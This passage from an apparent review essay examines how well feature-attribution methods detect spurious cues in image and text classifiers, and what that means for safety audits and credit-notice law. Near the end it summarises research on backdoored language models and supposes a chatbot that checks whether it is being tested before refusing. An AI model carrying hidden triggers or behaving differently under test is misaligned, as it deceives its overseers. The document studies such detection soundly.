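- The known-cue measure compares a reliant network's map, for an image that contains the cue, with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a reliant network's map with a normal network's map for the same image *without* the cue. If the two look alike, someone who has only ordinary images gets no warning, so a low score is good.
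- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for an image *with* the cue. If the two look alike, the map doesn't show which network relies on the cue, so a low score is again good.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. As a rough guide, Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Known cue: tag | Known cue: blur | Concern: tag | Concern: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
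|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

All four methods can confirm that a model relies on a tag, and the results for stripes were similar. Adebayo and colleagues specify that the images must contain the suspected cue and that the attribution must explain the score for the class the cue goes with. None of the methods could confirm reliance on the blur, even for someone who knew about it. The blur covers only the background of each image, so it has a definite location, but the methods' maps bore little resemblance to the ideal map of that region.

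Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. This follows for Guided Backprop, which scores 0.75, but not for the other three methods, whose scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the reliant and normal networks' maps already look different on ordinary images. The difference may still be no use to an auditor, who has no normal version of the network for comparison. It may not even come from the cue, since retraining from a new seed also changes maps. Comparing two normal networks would show how much of the difference is due to retraining.

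### False alarms

Of the four methods, Guided Backprop is best at marking a known tag, but it also gives the most false alarms about it. Its maps also changed little when every weight was randomised, so it would probably mark a conspicuous tag for almost any network.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' maps with the ideal map of the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient scored 0.76 for normal networks and 0.71 for reliant ones, so it marked the tag slightly better in networks that didn't rely on the tag. IG scored 0.77 for normal networks and 0.79 for reliant ones. On hand X-rays, IG distinguished the two kinds of network to some extent, scoring 0.46 for normal networks and 0.67 for reliant ones.

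When a map highlights the tag for a normal network, the alarm is false only if someone takes it to mean that the tag decides the predictions. A non-zero attribution from IG proves that the function depends on those pixels, and nothing in this experiment contradicts the proof. The tag can still switch a normal network's prediction on nearly a tenth of the test images, and it can shift the scores on all of them, even where the prediction stays the same. The alarm is easy to check because the highlighted tag gives the auditor a named candidate, and the auditor can compute its spurious score. The auditor can't run this check on a cue that the maps miss.

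### Two hundred people

Similarity scores are a poor substitute for having people look at the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence-function results, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

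| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the unwarned participants to reject the reliant model. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV has an advantage because someone has already listed the suspicious concept for it to test. Adebayo and colleagues found that its scores for other concepts gave no sign of an untested cue. They also tried a version that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

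The paper's conclusion that none of the methods was effective without a warning is a little too harsh. Unwarned users of SmoothGrad and TCAV gave the reliant model a median rating of 3, one point lower than the normal model, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. The explanations seem to have made users uneasy about the reliant model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that is undecided about a faulty classifier may well install it.

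### A classifier that reads heatmaps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They first criticised the similarity measures. In a toy test, maps of pure noise scored 0.97 on the known-cue measure, against 1.00 for an ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. The results may differ because the constant in the structural similarity formula pushes the score towards 1 when maps have little contrast.

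Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second network, a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks on computer-drawn shapes, each from different initial weights. They computed IG maps from 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to predict from a single map whether its network was reliant. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks; guessing would score 0.5. The "hardest images" in the table neither contain the cue nor belong to the class it goes with.

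| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier recognised almost perfectly which networks relied on the cue, using maps of images that did not contain it. Cardozo and colleagues report that such maps show no obvious sign that a person could use. The test also avoids the problem of seeds, because a difference that came only from the initial weights would not carry over to new networks.

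The result doesn't contradict the study of 200 people, because Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps look and what people do with them, while a divergence score measures how much information about reliance a trained classifier can extract from a map. That classifier learned from 140 networks whose status the researchers knew, so it detected a cue that somebody had already named and planted. An auditor with one pneumonia classifier and no suspected cue could not build such a detector. Training a detector on many planted cues and testing it on a different kind of cue would come closer to discovering one nobody has named. It would also help to test a detector that uses only the networks' scores, because if it did as well, the maps might add little.

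### How certain is the planted answer?

A network can ignore a planted cue if the rest of the image already predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by keeping each original label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise, and then adding the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so one that reliably does better must be using the cue. At $r = 0.5$, the original image doesn't help predict the new label.

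They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with $r = 0.5$, planting a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. On the about 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, SHAP did best of five methods. It placed 69% of its attribution inside the altered region, compared with the 40% expected from random attributions, since the region covered 40% of the image on average. SHAP was better at finding larger watermarks than smaller ones, although users need the most help with the small ones.

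Zhou and colleagues point out that a network can also use the *absence* of a cue. For example, it can classify a photograph as negative because it has no watermark. The maps were often better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests of added and deleted sentiment showed a similar asymmetry.

Even the flipped labels don't fully determine the right map, because they guarantee only that the network uses something in the altered region, not that it uses all of it or ignores everything else. A network can respond to the feathers in every photograph and still classify 95% correctly, so part of the 31% that SHAP placed elsewhere may be accurate. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can also leave informative cues unused. Each image contained informative objects at both the centre and the edge, and a network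 reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge.

One solution is to set a network's weights by hand. One such network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, counts the pixels of each target colour and reports the most common colour. It counts every coloured pixel equally and ignores the background, so the correct attribution is known exactly. IG failed the test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a grey only 20 steps out of 255 brighter than black. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of similar colour opposite signs.

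Zhang and colleagues conclude that IG needs the correct baseline, but part of its success with that baseline is automatic, because IG assigns zero to every pixel that equals the baseline. IG would leave the background unmarked just as completely for an untrained network. To choose a baseline this way for an X-ray, the auditor would have to know in advance which parts of the image are harmless.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers do a "dry run" in which they train networks that must use a known cue and check that their attribution method highlights it. For the hospital, this could expose a method that fails to highlight a white token against a white baseline. But highlighting tokens correctly would not show that the method can also detect a difference in blur between two hospitals' scanners.

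### Planted cues in language models

Planting a cue is easier in text, because the cue can be a single word. Zhou and colleagues randomly relabelled beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their network exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, which some people use as an attribution, and that was close to their 7.9% share of the words.

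*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted words as shortcuts in the training data of two older kinds of text classifier, BERT and LSTM models. Some of the most popular configurations of attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Sarpong and Commey consider this kind of test important because it provides a known answer about the model, which human annotations can't. Annotators mark the words a person would use, but a model can reach the same answer from different words.

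More recent work uses subtler cues. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment. A "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones, and these reviews made up just 0.3% of the training set. Putting the "bad" actor into positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into negative ones reduced it from 70% to 33%.

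Eshuijs and colleagues then found that a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the late layers were detecting the name and pushing the prediction towards one label. Switching off these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. Based on this finding, they built an attribution method that adds up how much label information each word sends through such heads. They compared it with IG and LIME on 1,000 positive reviews, using each review once with the planted name and once with a random name, to see whether the planted name got larger attributions. The new method and LIME separated the two kinds of name better than IG did. The new method needed one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

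This is still a test of confirmation, because it scores only the names. To discover the shortcut, a user would have to notice one actor's name among all the words in thousands of reviews and suspect that it mattered. The method also highlighted ratings such as "4/10" in reviews without a planted name, which is some evidence of wider use, but researchers already knew about that shortcut.

Work on backdoors, where a planted trigger makes a model misbehave, has a similar limit. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a trigger that makes a language model continue in French, and uses gradient attributions to rank the features of sparse autoencoders. Three candidate features reached the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of 50 triggered prompts. But the candidates came from comparing triggered prompts with controls, so the researchers had to know the trigger beforehand. The paper treats attribution only as supporting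 evidence, because a late-layer feature can get a high attribution for helping to produce French even if changing that feature doesn't control the backdoor.

Two other approaches don't require naming the cue. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to flag individual responses in which a backdoor has fired. Its method separated triggered from ordinary responses almost perfectly, including when the trigger depended on the model inferring the user's job from a biography. That could be very useful for monitoring, but the method can't flag a backdoor until its trigger occurs, and separating the responses doesn't by itself identify the trigger.

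*Hide and Seek* (2026) looks for the opposite clue, whether *legitimate* features get less credit than they should. It trains image classifiers with increasingly strong shortcuts and checks whether attributions to real concepts shrink as accuracy on clean images falls. They don't always shrink. For one concept-based method on photographs of faces, the correlation between attribution and accuracy was −0.84, so the real concepts got more credit as the classifier relied on them less. The test also compares several classifiers with known shortcut strengths, whereas an auditor usually has one classifier and no way to tell how much credit the lungs should get.

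### Do attributions help people decide?

Fraud analysts, unlike auditors, judge individual cases with the model's help. Sarpong and Commey observe that tests with domain experts on deployed tasks are rare, though often the most relevant to decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to such a test in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, which collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including real card payments and applications for credit. Reviewers decided whether each case was risky after seeing a risk score, usually with a chart of the four largest Shapley attributions and short sentences derived from them. In the control condition, they got no explanation.

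The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features. The table gives odds ratios for five of them. A ratio of 1 means the same as with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average over all explanations for clarity.

| Missing features replaced by | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
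| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values from random cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value from a different random case | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The conditional version, which can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, increased confidence the most. Standard measures of explanation quality, such as deletion and sparsity, did not predict which explanations people found clear.

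Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Confidence without accuracy is consistent with that bias, but to establish it, one would also have to show that explanations made people more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. People were much less likely to decide correctly when the model's score was further from the truth, but that estimate pools all the conditions, including the one without explanations. The accuracy figures are also imprecise. For the version with the best result, the standard error is compatible with odds ratios from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

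People who work with attributions are more positive about them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common kind, used by 70.6%, who named 16 techniques. Asked why they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. Among respondents, 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

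The most common check, also at 44.1%, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. This is a weak defence against an unknown cue. A radiologist expects the map to highlight the lungs, and a classifier that relies on the token could produce such a map for any X-ray without the token.

Even so, about three-quarters of respondents said that explanations had helped significantly (44.1%) or moderately (32.4%). Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners sometimes praise explanations they misunderstand. Participants in the fraud study also became more confident without making better decisions. But much of the reported benefit could be real. More than half of the respondents wanted to debug a model or understand patterns in their data. For those purposes, a map that yields a few candidates can save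 work even if most are false alarms, because a developer can test each one. Only 8.8% named regulatory compliance as a goal, which means few of these reports come from people who needed an attribution to show that a model was free of unknown cues.

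## Using an attribution in a safety argument

People rarely spell out how a heatmap is supposed to support a decision. The auditor who saw dark patches over the hospital token, and reported that the classifier ignores it, was relying on an argument like this:

1. On a batch of X-rays, IG gave the token almost no credit.
2. IG satisfies dummy, so it gives no credit to a feature on which the classifier does not depend.
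3. If the token gets almost no credit on such a batch, the classifier does not depend on it.
4. Therefore, the classifier ignores the token.

The heatmaps support the statement about the batch, and dummy is a theorem. The argument fails because the auditor also assumes that little credit means no dependence. This reverses dummy, which guarantees only that an input the model does not depend on gets zero credit.

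The premise would still fail with better heatmaps, because even an exact map that passes the randomisation test can assign zero credit to a feature the classifier uses. This can happen because of the choice of baseline or because positive and negative credit cancel.

An equally common bridging premise is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have claimed this, and hold that no standard method supports it without strong assumptions about how the data arose. Those assumptions matter for claims about the world, such as whether a treatment works. One can test a claim about the model's own response by changing the feature and running the model.

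### Testing the token directly

To replace the failed premise, the auditor can draw X-rays at random from those the hospital processes, swap the token on each for a randomly chosen one from another hospital, and compare the classifier's scores before and after. As a control, the auditor can also replace the original token on each X-ray with a different one from the X-ray's own hospital. If both swaps change the score equally, the editing itself is probably responsible.

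Suppose the auditor does this on 3,000 X-rays and no score moves by more than 0.01. The argument is now:

1. In 3,000 random swaps, no score moved by more than 0.01.
2. The X-rays and tokens are a random sample of those the hospital will encounter.
3. The edited X-rays are realistic enough for their scores to be informative.
4. Therefore, with 95% confidence, fewer than one such swap in 1,000 would move a score by more than 0.01.

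Anyone who disputes these premises can check them. For example, a radiologist can try to pick out the edited images, and the hospital can compare the sample with its records. The auditor should fix the threshold of 0.01 before the test, based on the size of change that could affect a patient's treatment. The conclusion covers only this network, so the hospital would have to repeat the test after retraining.

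It is also narrower than the hospital may want. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify where it came from. A classifier could therefore pass every token swap and still give higher scores to X-rays from Mount Sinai. To test for that, the auditor would need X-rays of comparable patients from several hospitals.

### A claim about a language model

The same mistake is easy to make about a language model's internal process. Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot refuses harmful requests without first checking whether it is being tested. The evidence is attribution graphs for 100 refusals, none of which contains a unit labelled as detecting tests. The bridging premise is that any such unit would appear in the graphs under a recognisable label. But the researchers may have pruned such a unit because its credit was too small, its positive and negative credit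 may have cancelled out, or they may have labelled it wrongly.

If the developer mainly cares about behaviour, the graphs are unnecessary. They can write pairs of requests that differ only in how much they look like a test and compare the refusal rates. To test a claim about the process, the developer also has to intervene inside the model. They would find units whose activity differs between tests and ordinary use, turn that activity down, and see whether the refusal rate changes more than when they turn down randomly chosen units by the same amount. A larger change would refute the claim. If nothing changes, the developer can say only that these units didn't matter on these requests, since other units may carry the same information.

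Finding units with suitable labels does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which explanations from sparse autoencoders were inadequate for steering language models and did worse than simpler methods.

Developers who publish attributions as evidence should therefore publish the matching interventions. Guide Labs did not publish them for Steerling-8B's attributions to input words. A developer who cites attribution graphs should also report how many prompts were tried and how many of them produced a readable graph, because readers can learn little about the rest from a few well-chosen graphs.

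### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States use attributions to meet a legal duty. When they refuse credit, they must send an adverse action notice or tell the applicant about the right to obtain reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one with an unclear link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. The Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

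A notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The lender also doesn't promise that improving a listed factor would lead to approval. But by listing a factor, the lender does claim that the model used it. This favours baseline or interventional Shapley values over conditional ones, which can credit a factor that the model never uses.

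The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the reasons and accepts others that produce substantially similar results. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the passing score, or below the average for all applicants. Both methods compare the applicant's points with an average, so they are familiar attributions for a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, but difficulties arise when factors interact.

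Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They compare the declined applicant $D$ with an approved reference applicant $A$ and divide the difference $f(x^D) - f(x^A)$ among the factors, where $f$ is the log-odds of default, using baseline Shapley values with $A$ as the baseline. The lender then lists the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues, who report that the bank later filed a patent application, show that this is the same as choosing the notice whose factors have the highest mean contribution. They also restate the ranking as a faithfulness measure, in which one replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and gives each group a particular weight. The best notice is the one for which the drop in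 log-odds correlates most strongly with the share of its factors that were replaced.

#### Whom to compare the applicant with

Nair and colleagues do not prescribe a reference applicant. They note that lenders commonly use someone with values at or near the best in the approved range, and suggest that a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each predictor.

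Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting supports a reference close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is meant partly to show applicants where they fell short. An applicant compared with an excellent borrower may be told about a weakness that most approved borrowers share. The argument is good, but the law doesn't require such a reference, because the CFPB's other example uses the average of all applicants.

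Even when the reference consists of applicants who narrowly passed, someone must choose which ones to include. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate an applicant who has a recent serious delinquency (a seriously overdue debt) and is using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency makes the largest contribution when the reference is a broad sample of narrow passes. For the same applicant and model, revolving credit makes the largest contribution when the reference is limited to narrow passes with more similar delinquency histories, who use 27% of their credit on average.

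The broad sample is closer to the CFPB's example, though a notice listing four reasons might well include both factors. Even then, a contribution from revolving credit wouldn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, because Sudjianto and Burakov treat all three as one factor.

#### How to rank factors that interact

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which Shapley values would lead a credit applicant to focus on the wrong factors. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

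| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds from correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it. Listing all four factors would solve the problem here, but not in a model with dozens of them.

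Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, and Shanklin and colleagues don't either. A lender could reduce the harm by computing both columns and checking any factor that ranks high in only one of them.

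These duties remain in force despite recent changes in American policy. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about notices, including one from 2022 confirming that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation still stand. A further rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, left the notice requirement in place. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the rule's three main changes concern unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programmes.

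An accurate notice is still poor evidence that a model is fair. Congress intended notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, but a notice that lists four reasons could omit a protected characteristic that made the fifth-largest contribution. An investigator who suspects discrimination should change that characteristic directly and record the scores, then test features likely to stand in for it.

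### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act gives people a more general right. Under Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, they can ask the organisation using certain high-risk systems for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

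The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) names assessing loan applications as one of the high-risk uses. A pneumonia classifier would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Medical devices come under a different annex, so the classifier's patients would probably have to rely on other laws.

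Article 86 does not mention attributions or specify how many reasons an explanation must give. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. A ranked list of factors may not be enough for that. A borrower contesting a refusal needs to know which recorded values the lender used, and would benefit from knowing whether correcting one would change the result.

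It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). But Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that the delay covers every obligation.

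On that reading, the right already applies. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't cover any of them before then. A court or the Commission may have to decide.

### Ten things to report

Neither legal system specifies how a lender should document an attribution. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for any study that reports or relies on an attribution. The table lists each item and how it applies to the hospital token.

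| | What to report | Why it matters for the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training and the output explained | The claim must be about the deployed classifier |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the map was processed | Clipping or rescaling can hide a faint token |
| 3 | The baseline | A white baseline hides a white token |
| 4 | How the method represents a missing feature | It determines whether credit proves that the model uses the token |
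| 5 | The path or sampling scheme | Different paths divide credit differently |
| 6 | The axioms the method satisfies and violates | Without dummy, credit may go to an unused token |
| 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | A small attribution may be numerical error |
| 8 | The result of a randomisation test | An untrained network may give the same map |
| 9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | These test the map more than the claim about the token |
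| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply | The auditor should mention cancellation |

Items 3, 4 and 6 are the most directly relevant to a safety claim because they determine whether a non-zero attribution proves dependence. Item 8 can disqualify an attribution map. Item 1 is easy to overlook, but it is important because a finding about one network may not hold for its replacement. Item 9 is the weakest because it lets authors choose from measures that can rank the same attributions in opposite orders.

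One of Sarpong and Commey's examples is a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 columns of data. The report describes exact Shapley values with 1,000 reference records, a passed randomisation test and an infidelity of 0.012. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. This is enough for someone else to reproduce the attributions. But it doesn't show a lender whether the model would still work for applicants with unusual incomes, or a borrower whether a higher income would change the decision.

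The checklist is meant to help readers judge whether an attribution suits their question, but it has no item for authors to state that question. A shorter checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues comes closer, with an item on whether any experiment could refute the main claim. For a safety argument, the useful additions would be the exact claim, the premise that connects the attribution to it, and the result of a direct test. The hospital's auditor would have had trouble supplying the connecting premise.

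### Do direct tests make attributions unnecessary?

The argument based on 3,000 token swaps uses no attribution. A dark heatmap adds almost nothing to the case if the classifier passes the swap test, and it can't make up for a failure. Anyone who can compute IG can also run the model, so lack of access doesn't justify skipping the test. The critics are therefore right that, for a claim about a named feature, a direct test makes the attribution unnecessary as evidence.

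The case for using attributions is that they help people choose what to test. An X-ray has thousands of regions, and a language model has far more internal connections than anyone can intervene on one by one. An attribution can rank all the regions or connections with little computation.

How much this helps depends on how good the ranking is. Suppose a developer has listed 200 possible cues, one of which the model relies on, and has time to test only 20. Choosing at random would find the cue 10% of the time. An attribution is worth using if it puts the cue in the top 20 more often than that, and more often than methods that take less work, such as looking for patterns in the model's errors. Developers can estimate this by testing the attribution on planted cues, though real cues may be harder to find.

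Most research on explanations has addressed questions other than whether attributions speed up the search for faults. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. In their separate survey of people who use explanations, 38.2% had trouble fitting them into their work. These figures don't show that attributions fail to speed up the search, but there is less evidence that they do than their popularity suggests.

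The larger risk is that an auditor stops looking because the attribution map is reassuring. A dark patch over the token could give the auditor the same unearned confidence that attributions gave reviewers in the fraud study. A simple precaution is to reserve some tests for a random sample of the features that the attribution ranked low. If 300 of them are tested and none has an effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the low-ranked features would have an effect in the same test. If several do have an effect, the auditor has learned that the model uses them and that the ranking missed them.
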